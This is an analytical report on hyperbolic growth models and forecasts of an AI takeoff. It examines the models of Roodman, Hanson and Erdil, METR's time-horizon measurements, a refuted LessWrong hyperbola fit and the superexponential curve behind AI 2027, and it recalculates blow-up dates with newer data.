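One of these dates has already passed, but the two rows that use the preferred series are more informative. Extending the data by nineteen years, from 2000 to 2019, moved the date sixteen years later, from 2031 to 2047. The population date shifts even further, to a median of 2175, once the data include the fall in fertility.

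The blow-up date keeps moving because recent growth has been slower than the curve implies. On a smooth curve with p = 1.55 and a blow-up in 2047, the world economy would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.6% a year. At that rate, with the same exponent, the blow-up would come around 2069 (own calculations, ignoring noise and decay).

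Roodman's own tests show the same weakness. He repeated his test of the 1820 forecast for other years from 1600 to 2019. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles, in no particular order. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four observations since 1990 were all low. So growth was faster than the model predicts in the nineteenth century, and has since been slower and steadier than it predicts.

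When Roodman fitted the model to data starting in 1 million BCE, it implied a 98% chance that an economy of that time would never take off. Only one of 99 simulated histories took off. Roodman thinks the model is surely incomplete, though humanity may also have been extraordinarily lucky. The model has only one variable, so it can't represent the long Malthusian balance between income and population.

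Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, plausibly argues that growth theory and the fall in fertility together explain both the long acceleration in growth and its steadiness over the past century and a half. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that if each new idea takes more effort than the last, even exponential growth requires the population to grow exponentially. Output can accelerate if it feeds back into population, but when that feedback stops, there is no reason to expect the growth rate to keep rising. On this account, the output and population forecasts both depend on a feedback that has broken down.

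Roodman replies that steady growth is hard to explain. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per person has grown steadily at about 1.7% a year since 1820. If population growth were what sustained progress, growth in output per person should have slowed. He therefore thinks it is hard to rule out that the last century or two are a temporary departure from the older acceleration. This is a fair objection to assuming that growth will stay steady forever, but it does not restore the case for 2047, because a departure of unknown length makes that year no more likely than any later one.

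He doesn't expect infinite output either. In one simulation, he added natural resources that economic activity uses up. As the explosion approached, resources collapsed and output fell to zero. He takes the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and considers AI the most plausible cause of a further surge.

### How far to trust the ancient figures

An exponent fitted to twelve thousand years of output depends on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, made this objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He looked for evidence that the growth rate had risen with the size of the economy since the beginning of farming and found very little. He considers the early figures close to guesswork and is confident only about the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution.

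Roodman takes his population figures up to 1900 largely from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their early estimates: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." A widely used historical database puts the uncertainty in population estimates at 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Sources rarely disagree by more than 30%, but that is partly because authors copied and adjusted one another's work. Shared errors do not appear as scatter in the data, so the standard error of a fitted exponent is too small.

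Estimates of output per person are even less certain. Roodman assumes $400 a year until 10,000 BCE. There are few estimates between then and 1500, and he fills the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling slightly after the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe. He also found an apparent error in a published estimate of the early human population. The paper's stated inputs give 9.65 million people, but the printed figure is half a million.

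He replies that the result survives changes in the data. He gave the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones. He also lowered and then raised all the figures in proportion to their uncertainty, and the median date moved by at most four years. This shows that the date does not depend heavily on the general level of the ancient figures. It is a weaker test of whether growth accelerated gradually, because moving every early figure in the same direction leaves that pattern largely in place. If the pattern is an artefact of how scholars filled gaps in the data, both altered series still contain it.

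If Garfinkel is right that only the industrial acceleration is certain, the record contains one large increase in the growth rate, much like the one in training compute around 2010. A single increase is not enough to distinguish a power law from a switch between two steady growth rates.

### A sequence of exponentials

Robin Hanson proposed a model of such switches in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He described two million years of world output as a sum of exponentials, each with its own starting size and growth rate:

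c = a₁e^(g₁t) + a₂e^(g₂t) + a₃e^(g₃t) + …

The faster modes start out far smaller, so each has no noticeable effect for a long time. When one eventually overtakes the slower modes, the economy appears to go through a revolution. After the last mode takes over, growth settles at a constant rate, so there is no blow-up date.

When growth switches from one exponential mode to a faster one, total output can look strongly hyperbolic. If the second mode grows ten times as fast as the first, the local exponent is close to one while either mode dominates. Between those periods it rises to about 3, when the fast mode makes up an eleventh of output, and then falls back (own calculation). An analyst who measured growth near the peak would find an exponent well above one and project an early blow-up date, but the growth rate would then level off.

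Hanson's model fits the pattern in Roodman's tests, where output was above the forecasts in the nineteenth century and below them in recent decades. It also has more parameters, because each new mode has its own size and growth rate, so it should follow the bumps more closely. Roodman points out the strange implication that, if every mode was present from the start, the growth process behind modern industry already existed in an immeasurably small amount among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. The model also doesn't explain what caused the revolutions it describes.

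Another acceleration is still possible. Hanson used the spacing and size of past growth modes to project the next one, and suggested that output would then double in a matter of days. Roodman observes that an endless series of such modes would amount to a singularity. A single new mode could transform the economy without a singularity, but its timing could only be estimated from the few transitions on record, because the growth rate between transitions doesn't indicate when the next one will come.

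## A 2022 model of AI investment with a borrowed exponent

Ege Erdil's *Hyperbolic takeoff*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 9 April 2022, uses Roodman's exponent for world output in a forecast about AI. It was a winner in the AI Progress Essay Contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus. The essay estimates how long growth would take to blow up after the arrival of human-level AI, meaning AI that can substitute for human effort in general, and its simplest calculation gives eight months.

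### Before and after human-level AI

Let f be the resources that go into improving AI, as a fraction of current yearly world output, and let x be the output of AI systems on the same scale. Erdil assumes that people do the improving at first, so that

dx/dt = r f^(1+B)

B is p − 1, and r is a constant that sets the speed. AI's own output does not appear on the right-hand side. If investment stays constant, x grows by the same amount every year, so it never becomes infinite.

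Once AI can replace human effort, its output can also go into improving AI, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = r (x+f)^(1+B)

This is hyperbolic growth with p = 1+B. Erdil then leaves out f and treats x(0) as everything that society devotes to improving AI on the day human-level AI arrives. The time left is

x(0)^(−B) / (B r)

When x = 1, its growth rate is r. So r is the growth rate self-improving AI would have if it were as large as today's world economy. When x(0) = 1, the formula reduces to the usual 1/((p−1)g).

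### Where the two numbers come from

Erdil took a B of about 0.5 from Roodman's fit to world output. He applied it to AI because B has no units. If human history had run a thousand times faster, a fit would give a much larger r but the same B, so the exponent might be the same for very different systems that improve themselves.

The exponent B might carry over to AI investment, but a number without units can still differ between systems, and B differs even between measures of the same economy. Roodman obtained values from 0.43 to 0.63 for world output, depending on which years he included, but 1.70 for world output per person. For output per person in France, he obtained 0.945.

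Erdil also offers a rough upper limit on B. If the world economy grew 0.1% a year around 1 CE, a smooth hyperbola would have reached a singularity 1,000/B years later, so a B above one would have put the singularity before 1001. The same formula, however, puts it in 2001 for a B of 0.5 (own calculation). The limit is sensitive to the assumed growth rate, which nobody measured, and Erdil's model for AI leaves out the random shocks in Roodman's.

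For r, Erdil used the first equation and figures for the AI industry in 2021. The research firm Gartner had put AI software revenue at $51 billion. Estimates of investment varied more. One put total AI investment at $77.5 billion in 2021, another put investment in AI start-ups at over $75 billion in 2020, and his own estimate for training large models was only $1 billion to $10 billion. He settled on revenue of $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022, and investment of about $100 billion. With world output at $100 trillion, revenue rose by 10^(−4) of world output in a year and investment was 10^(−3), so

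10^(−4) = r × (10^(−3))^1.5 = r × 10^(−4.5)

and r is √10, or about 3. Roodman's fit gives about 0.05 on the same scale, so by this measure AI improves about 60 times as fast as human civilisation.

Most of that speed comes from B. In 2021, $100 billion of investment came with $10 billion of extra yearly revenue, or ten cents per dollar. In the model, each dollar achieves more when total investment is larger. If investment grows from a thousandth of world output to all of it, the return per dollar is multiplied by 1,000^0.5, or about 32, and rises from 0.1 to 3.2 (own calculation). With B = 0, the same data would have AI growing 10% a year with no blow-up.

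### Eight months, starting from an unknown day

For the simplest case, Erdil supposed that human-level AI arrived at once and that the world devoted its entire output to improving it, so x(0) = 1. The time left is then

1 / (0.5 × 3) = 2/3 of a year, or eight months

World output follows (1 − 3t/2)^(−2) and first doubles after about 70 days. Erdil took this as moderately strong evidence against takeoffs of around a month, at least if human-level AI arrives soon, while the economy is still near its present size.

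The model predicts a duration but does not predict when it begins. It is consistent with human-level AI arriving in 2030 or in 2070. To get a calendar date, a forecaster must add eight months to an arrival date from another source, and that date may be wrong by decades.

Erdil called the assumption x(0) = 1 "fishy". If the world tried to spend everything on AI, the prices of chips and other inputs would rise, and the money would buy much less than the calculation implies. He doubted that more than 10% to 20% of world output could usefully go to AI. At that level, the wait is between 18 and 25 months in an economy of the 2022 size (own calculation). Erdil kept the eight-month figure by applying it to a later economy, after world output had doubled two to three times. He expected an economy of that size if human-level AI arrived between 2060 and 2080, dates that agreed with Metaculus forecasts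 at the time.

He also ran the model with uncertain inputs. B followed a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. r followed a lognormal distribution with a median of 3, where one standard deviation multiplies or divides r by 3. The starting value x(0) was P, the size of the world economy on arrival, times q, the fraction devoted to AI. The table gives the waits. The last row replaces P with today's economy and keeps his other distributions (own calculation, using a lognormal approximation that also reproduces his first row).

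| Size of the economy when human-level AI arrives | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's own distribution | 1 month | 3 months | 1 year |
| Metaculus forecasters' expectations | 4 months | 1 year | 3 years |
| Same size as in 2022 | 1.1 years | 2.6 years | 5.9 years |

Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest* summarises the essay by the three-month median, but that figure depends on a very large economy. Erdil's distribution for P has a median of e^4.5, or 90 times the world output of 2022. At 3% growth a year, the world economy would take about 150 years to reach that size (own calculation). Erdil notes that in this model a later arrival means a faster takeoff, because growth starts from a larger base.

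The percentiles also leave out two sources of doubt. First, B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it is almost never zero or less, and the simulation practically excludes a future with no blow-up. Second, Erdil drew B and r independently, although he had calculated r by assuming a value of B. The 2021 data give r = 1.6 if B is 0.4 and r = 6.3 if B is 0.6 (own calculation), so changing B without adjusting r understates how much the borrowed exponent matters.

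### What readers objected to

The writer Gwern Branwen challenged the cost figures in the comments. Erdil had multiplied the reported cost of final training runs by 10 to 100, a range he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and put the total cost of GPT-3 at $100 million to $1 billion. Gwern replied that OpenAI did not have a billion dollars to spend on GPT-3 and recalled Sam Altman putting the total at around $20 million. OpenAI had trained many tiny models to learn how performance changed with size, then did one large run that used about 90% of the compute. Gwern thought a multiplier of two or three was much more reasonable, and concluded that AI models earned substantially more than they cost.

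Erdil agreed that he should have asked Gwern beforehand, but he thought $20 million was too low once researchers' time was included. For a team of 100 people at $200 an hour, that amount would pay for only about 120 working days each. He added that a factor of three would not change much.

Erdil was right that the dispute over GPT-3 barely changes the eight-month estimate, because his $100 billion came from broad investment figures. But if true investment was a third as large, r rises by a factor of 3^1.5, or 5.2, and eight months becomes six or seven weeks (own calculation). Gwern's correction would therefore make the takeoff faster if it applied to the whole industry.

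Erdil also said in reply that his equations work better for total investment in a field than for a single model, because each developer benefits from the others' work. But r also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of "AI", and no boundary is obviously right. For one hundredth of the industry, with one hundredth of the investment and one hundredth of the revenue growth, the same formula gives an r ten times as large, since 0.01/0.01^1.5 = 10 (own calculation).

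Another reader questioned the essay's claim that human involvement is the main constraint on chip production, because labour makes up only 20% to 30% of the cost of a modern chip factory. Erdil answered with a standard production function, in which output is L^α K^(1−α) for labour L and capital K. Labour's share of costs is then always α, however scarce workers become. If α is 0.25 and the number of workers is fixed, capital can grow only until all investment goes on replacing worn-out machines. Labour then limits output completely while still accounting for a quarter of costs.

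The reader conceded the point. The reply shows that a low cost share doesn't prove labour is unimportant, but it doesn't show that labour is the main bottleneck in practice. In the same formula, doubling capital without adding workers still raises output by 68% (own calculation), so factories could expand a long way before the limit became severe.

The third objection was Amdahl's law, by which the part of a program that must run in sequence limits the gain from adding processors. If 5% of the work is sequential, no number of processors can make the program more than 20 times as fast. Erdil had written that a billion dollars of computing would speed up any current deep-learning system enormously. He agreed that the law applies, but pointed out that researchers had already replaced recurrent networks, which process text in sequence, with transformers, which do much more in parallel. He also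 took an r only one or two orders of magnitude above civilisation's as a sign that such obstacles were already having an effect.

The example of transformers is good, but the argument from r is weak. Erdil inferred r from revenue in a year when people did the research, so it does not measure how well self-improving AI would use extra processors. A limit of this kind should also become more severe as systems grow, which would lower the exponent at large x and could remove the blow-up.

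### The estimate with data for 2025 and 2026

AI revenue and investment are now far larger, so the calculation can start closer to the scale it tries to predict. Gartner (2026) put AI software revenue at $282.9 billion in 2025 and, in May, forecast $453.2 billion for 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives corporate AI investment of $581.7 billion in 2025. With world output at $120 trillion, the revenue gain is 0.00142 and investment is 0.00485, so

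r = 0.00142 / 0.00485^1.5 = 4.2

The wait from x(0) = 1 is 1/(0.5 × 4.2) years, or 5.7 months. The next table, calculated for this report with B = 0.5 throughout, shows that the agreement with Erdil's eight months is partly luck.

| Yearly revenue gain | Investment | r | Wait from x(0) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, AI software, 2021–22 | $100 billion (Erdil) | 3.2 | 7.6 months |
| The same | $360.7 billion (Stanford HAI, 2021) | 0.46 | 4.3 years |
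| $170 billion, AI software, 2025–26 | $581.7 billion, all corporate investment | 4.2 | 5.7 months |
| The same | $344.7 billion, private investment only | 9.2 | 2.6 months |
| The same | $975.6 billion, AI infrastructure (Gartner) | 1.9 | 12 months |
| $17 billion, AI models, 2025–26 | $581.7 billion, all corporate investment | 0.42 | 4.7 years |
| The same | $170.9 billion, private investment in generative AI | 2.7 | 9 months |

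Stanford HAI's figure for 2021 is more than three times Erdil's, mainly because it includes mergers, acquisitions and minority stakes. Much of that money changes who owns a company without paying for research, so the narrower figure for private investment may suit the model better. Gartner's revenue category, AI software, may have widened since 2021 as vendors added AI to products they already sold. The model treats r as a constant, but with Stanford HAI's broad measure in both years, r rises ninefold between 2021 and 2025.

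In its newer November forecasts, Gartner expects AI software revenue to rise from $458 billion in 2026 to $649 billion in 2027, and infrastructure spending to total $1.56 trillion in 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026). If infrastructure spending counts as investment, r falls to 1.1 and the wait lengthens to 22 months, compared with 12 months a year earlier (own calculation).

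The effect of B is larger still. The next table recalculates r for each B, as the method requires (own calculation).

| B | Wait with Erdil's 2021 figures | Wait with 2025–26 figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 years | 20 years |
| 0.3 | 4.2 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.43 (Roodman's lowest for world output) | 14 months | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 7.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 0.55 (Roodman's preferred value) | 4.9 months | 4.0 months |
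| 0.63 (Roodman's highest for world output) | 2.5 months | 2.3 months |
| 1 | 4 days | 6 days |

Varying the exponent within Roodman's range for world output is enough to change the original eight-month wait to anywhere between ten weeks and 14 months. If AI's exponent differs from the world economy's, the wait could be days or decades.

B cannot be estimated reliably from AI data by comparing how much revenue gains and investment rose between two years, because the result varies widely with the figures used. Stanford HAI's investment series gives 1+B = 9.0 for 2021 to 2025. Replacing its 2021 figure with Erdil's $100 billion lowers this to 1.7, and Gartner's infrastructure figures for 2025 and 2026 give 0.2 (own calculation). These comparisons also don't account for the delay between investment and revenue.

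### A gradual rise in automation

The eight-month calculation assumes that AI goes overnight from doing none of the work of improving AI to doing all of it. Erdil also described a gradual version:

dx/dt = r (f+x)^(ρ(1+B)) f^((1−ρ)(1+B))

ρ measures how far AI can replace people in that work. At ρ = 0 the equation reduces to the one for human research, and at ρ = 1 to the one for human-level AI. When AI's output is much larger than human investment, the exponent on x is ρ(1+B). Growth is hyperbolic when this exponent exceeds one, which happens when ρ exceeds 1/(1+B). With B = 0.5, that threshold is two thirds, so growth becomes hyperbolic before automation is complete.

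The blow-up is not close at that point. If the growth rate were 3 a year in each case and ρ stopped rising, the time left would be 6.7 years at ρ = 0.7, 1.7 years at 0.8 and 11 months at 0.9 (own calculation). The threshold also assumes that human investment doesn't keep pace with AI's output. If companies invest in proportion to what AI earns, f rises with x and the two powers add up to 1+B. Growth is then hyperbolic even at ρ = 0, so the blow-up doesn't require human-level AI.

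Predicting a takeoff date with this version of the model would require knowing how ρ changes over time. Erdil judged it infeasible to estimate this with the "meager amount of data" he had collected. It can't be estimated from revenue and investment totals, because they don't separate AI's contribution to research from people's. Erdil instead chose growth schedules for ρ that matched various views about when human-level AI would arrive, and simulated the results.

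In most of Erdil's simulations, the economy showed signs of the singularity a year or two ahead, and it typically grew 30% to 70% in the year before. The runs varied in whether takeoff was "slow" as the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines it, with world output doubling in four years before it ever doubles in one. Erdil gave even odds to a slow takeoff in this sense, 75% to an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and 95% to a big effect on economic growth years before the singularity.

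Davidson later modelled such a schedule. According to the *Astral Codex Ten* summary *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do them all. If ρ equalled that share and rose at a constant rate, it would pass two thirds after 21 months, leaving 15 months of potentially hyperbolic growth before full automation (own calculation). But the three-year estimate also comes from a model, and the share of all jobs that AI can do may differ greatly from its share of the work of improving AI.

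## Time horizons and other measures of AI ability

Erdil's model can't produce other dates without a date for human-level AI, which forecasters usually try to estimate from measures of what AI systems can do. Compute and spending are inputs to AI development, so someone who extrapolates them still has to guess how much is enough. Forecasters can extrapolate a trend in ability directly to a threshold, such as completing software work that takes a skilled person a month. Most tests don't allow this because their scores stop at 100%. A time horizon has no maximum. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called the test behind it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

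Time horizons have doubled faster since about 2024 than before, and several writers have fitted hyperbolas to them. The dates at which these curves go to infinity depend mostly on the shape the writer assumes, and some have already passed.

### From task results to a horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, starts by timing people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. With h for the time a person needs, the curve can be written as

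probability of success = 1 / (1 + (h/H)^b)

H is the 50% horizon, since the probability of success is one half when h = H, and b measures how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. If b is one, the agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of H.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and it does not mean that the agent can do half of all two-hour jobs. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times have no prior context for each task, like new hires, so an employee who knows the project would often be quicker.

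### Why the doubling time fell

METR's first paper on time horizons, in March 2025, found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
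|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress speeds up in both columns, but comparing them shows that part of the speed-up comes from the test. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

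Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the trend to November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Horizons were doubling about every 110 days, and public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. That doubling time is between the January figures for models released since 2023 and since 2024, so it doesn't show that growth sped up again during 2026.

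Three models that METR tested on both sets of tasks provide enough data to estimate a local exponent. The next table uses GPT-4 (March 2023), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and extends each curve to 20 November 2026 (own calculation).

| Tasks | The three horizons, in minutes | Local exponent | Blow-up date | Horizon on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
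| Original | 5.4, 56, 289 | 1.30 | January 2027 | about 6,000 hours |
| Enlarged set | 3.5, 60, 320 | 1.19 | November 2027 | about 225 hours |

Changing the tasks moved the date by ten months. The enlarged task set shows faster growth but a lower exponent, because it lowered GPT-4's horizon, which made early growth steeper. Both curves end far above the 27 hours METR found. Even an exponential that keeps the 2025 growth rate gives 49 hours. The comparison is rough because the November tasks differ from the January ones, but for the lower curve to be right, that difference would have to account for a factor of eight.

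The exponent was always uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At the bottom of that range the exponent is 0.98 and there is no blow-up, while at the top it is 1.31 and the blow-up should have come in June 2026 (own calculation). The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was even harder to measure because it had nearly exhausted the test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, a little above the long-run exponential. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, yet the November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast.

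In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis treating human completion times as uncertain. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor is the same for all models, it cancels out of the growth rate and changes neither the exponent nor the takeoff date. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. Such an error could arise if METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

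The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates from data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes a human, instead of assuming that each doubling adds the same amount. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this range between 2023 and early 2025, so steady progress would have looked like acceleration. This can account for some of the speed-up in 2024, but not for the fast growth later in 2025, when the leading models were already past 30 minutes.

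A change in training method explains more of the recent acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers, which works best where a computer can check the answer. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons grew about 3-fold a year before 2024 and 10-fold a year afterwards, and predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. On this account, the industry has been exploiting a new method whose adoption brings a one-time gain.

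Another test also shows the step. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates horizons from a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that they rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. Splitting that record at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024, gives a local exponent of 1.08 and a blow-up in 2032. Splitting it three months later, at o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, gives 0.77 and no blow-up (own calculation). The exponent changes because the horizon more than tripled between those two models, and the choice of split determines whether that jump falls in the earlier or the later period.

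The pace of progress may have stepped up a second time since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress inside one company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the difference. This is better evidence for an exponent above one than the public time horizons, because it includes a mechanism, AI speeding up AI research. But outsiders can't easily check it, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It also covers only a single doubling of speed, which is as consistent with a one-time step as with hyperbolic growth.

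### A blow-up found on LessWrong, and lost again

In 2025, soon after METR had measured GPT-5, a post on LessWrong announced in its title *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*. Its author expected a singularity by analogy with condensed matter physics, where some quantities grow without limit as a material approaches a critical point. The curve was

horizon = constant / (t* − t)^q

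which is the solution of the growth equation with q = 1/(p−1). The author chose q in advance and let the computer find the date. The last column of the table gives the time between a horizon of one month and an infinite one. The exponents are a conversion.

| q | Exponent p | Blow-up date | From one month to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 May 2026 | 32 days |
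| 3 | 1.33 | 15 November 2026 | 111 days |
| 4 | 1.25 | 29 May 2027 | 225 days |
| 5 | 1.2 | 11 December 2027 | 362 days |

The author preferred a q of three or less, partly because such powers in physics are usually near one. The author also believed that an AI able to do month-long tasks could do nearly any cognitive task, so time horizons should reach infinity within a few months of that point. The fit kept improving as q increased, and its error was well below the exponential's.

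A commenter called gjm read the code and found that the comparison was invalid. The program had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then judged both by their errors on the original scale. That scale gives the latest models nearly all the weight, since a 10% error on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, which is longer than GPT-4's entire horizon. The hyperbola had therefore been fitted mainly to those few models, while the exponential had been fitted to keep proportional errors small across all of them. When gjm fitted both curves to the original horizons, the exponential had a total error of 0.107 and the hyperbola with q = 2 had 0.141. Both have two adjustable numbers once q is fixed, so neither had an unfair advantage. The author checked, agreed and put a notice at the top of the post.

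gjm's figures count against an exponent of 1.5. They don't exclude 1.1, because the hyperbola turns into an exponential as q goes to infinity, and somewhere along the way its error must come down to 0.107. The steady improvement with rising q was already a hint that the data wanted something close to an exponential.

The horizon data contributed little to the dates beyond a growth rate, and the rest came from the author's choice of q. The time left before the blow-up is 1/((p−1)g), or q/g, where g is the growth rate. The exponential that gjm fitted has a growth rate of 1.84 a year, so each extra unit of q should postpone the blow-up by 1/1.84 years, or 198 days (own calculation). The dates in the table are 181 to 196 days apart.

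Three of the five dates have now passed, including every one the author thought plausible. The last of those came two days after von Foerster's doomsday, a coincidence the author noted in the post.

### The AI 2027 curve

The best-known use of a hyperbola for time horizons is in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. One of the forecasting models estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. The model started in 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and 40% to a "superexponential" curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

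The forecast came without an equation, so the critic titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked one out. If T₀ is the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each later one shrinks, all the doublings together take

T₀ + T₀(1−α) + T₀(1−α)² + … = T₀/α

With 4.5 months and 10%, that is 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. This is the growth equation again. Each doubling under that equation takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so 1−α = 2^(1−p), and

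p = 1 − log₂(1−α)

The table converts several values of α, with a first doubling of 4.5 months throughout (own calculation).

| Each doubling is shorter by | Exponent p | Time to blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.07 | 7.5 years |
| 8.4% (titotal's fit to METR's data) | 1.13 | 4.5 years |
| 10% (the model) | 1.15 | 3.75 years |
| 15% (a graph on the scenario's website) | 1.23 | 2.5 years |
| 20% | 1.32 | 1.9 years |

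The original simulation varied the doubling time, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9 months, but fixed α at 10%. titotal, a computational physicist, objected that α was one of the most influential numbers in the model and that nobody had explained the choice. The starting horizon has no effect on the blow-up date. When a Reddit user lowered it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings, the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most common date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

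The scenario's main argument for this shape was that long tasks need few skills beyond those that medium-length tasks require, so going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. The arithmetic is right, since each gap contains about six doublings and 0.9^6 is about a half. But titotal doubted that long tasks need so few extra skills, because training data contain far more worked examples of short tasks than of year-long ones. Fithian's later analysis found that, above 30 minutes, each doubling of human time adds roughly the same difficulty for AI, which gives no sign that doublings are getting easier. However, METR's tasks at the time extended little beyond a working day or two, and the claim was mostly about weeks and months.

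titotal also fitted the METR data with a second accelerating curve, in which the logarithm of the horizon follows a parabola. Both curves had three adjustable parameters and the difference in fit was negligible. One became infinite by 2030, and the other then stood at a few months. Ord gives a simple case of the second kind. If a measure grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continues, it grows roughly as e^(0.05t²) and never blows up. With 11 data points, as titotal had, nobody can tell such a curve from a hyperbola.

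Even the model's "exponential" option accelerated, because the simulation added a speed-up from AI's help with research. Applied to past years, that speed-up implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic estimated the help from AI tools at between 3% and 30%.

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo acknowledged that titotal had found some real mistakes and paid a $500 bounty for them. They agreed to correct the write-up but thought its main conclusions still held. They argued that a flawed model was worth publishing if it was the least bad one available and showed others where a forecast came from. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* partly sided with them, finding that titotal had in several places demanded too close a match with past data. That defence works for a forecast that openly rests on judgement, but not for the 10%, which was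 determined by neither the data nor a worked-out argument.

An updated version in mid-2025 treated α as uncertain. It also allowed the acceleration to begin later, at a randomly chosen horizon, with about a 90% probability that it would begin at some point. The forecasters' preferred version then put the median date for a superhuman coder in 2030. titotal welcomed the first change but saw no justification for the second. The later AI Futures Model kept a parameter for superexponential growth, but the project's latest forecasts rely mainly on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research.

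The 10% curve has fit later results better than the LessWrong hyperbolas have. Starting in April 2025 and leaving out the research speed-up, it gives an 80% horizon of 10.7 hours for 20 November 2026, while a plain exponential with the same first doubling gives 5.1 hours (own calculation). METR's figure of 27 hours is a 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is still about four times the 80% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon is nearly seven hours, which falls between the two curves. After almost 20 months, the curves differ by only a factor of two, less than the uncertainty in a single recent horizon estimate.

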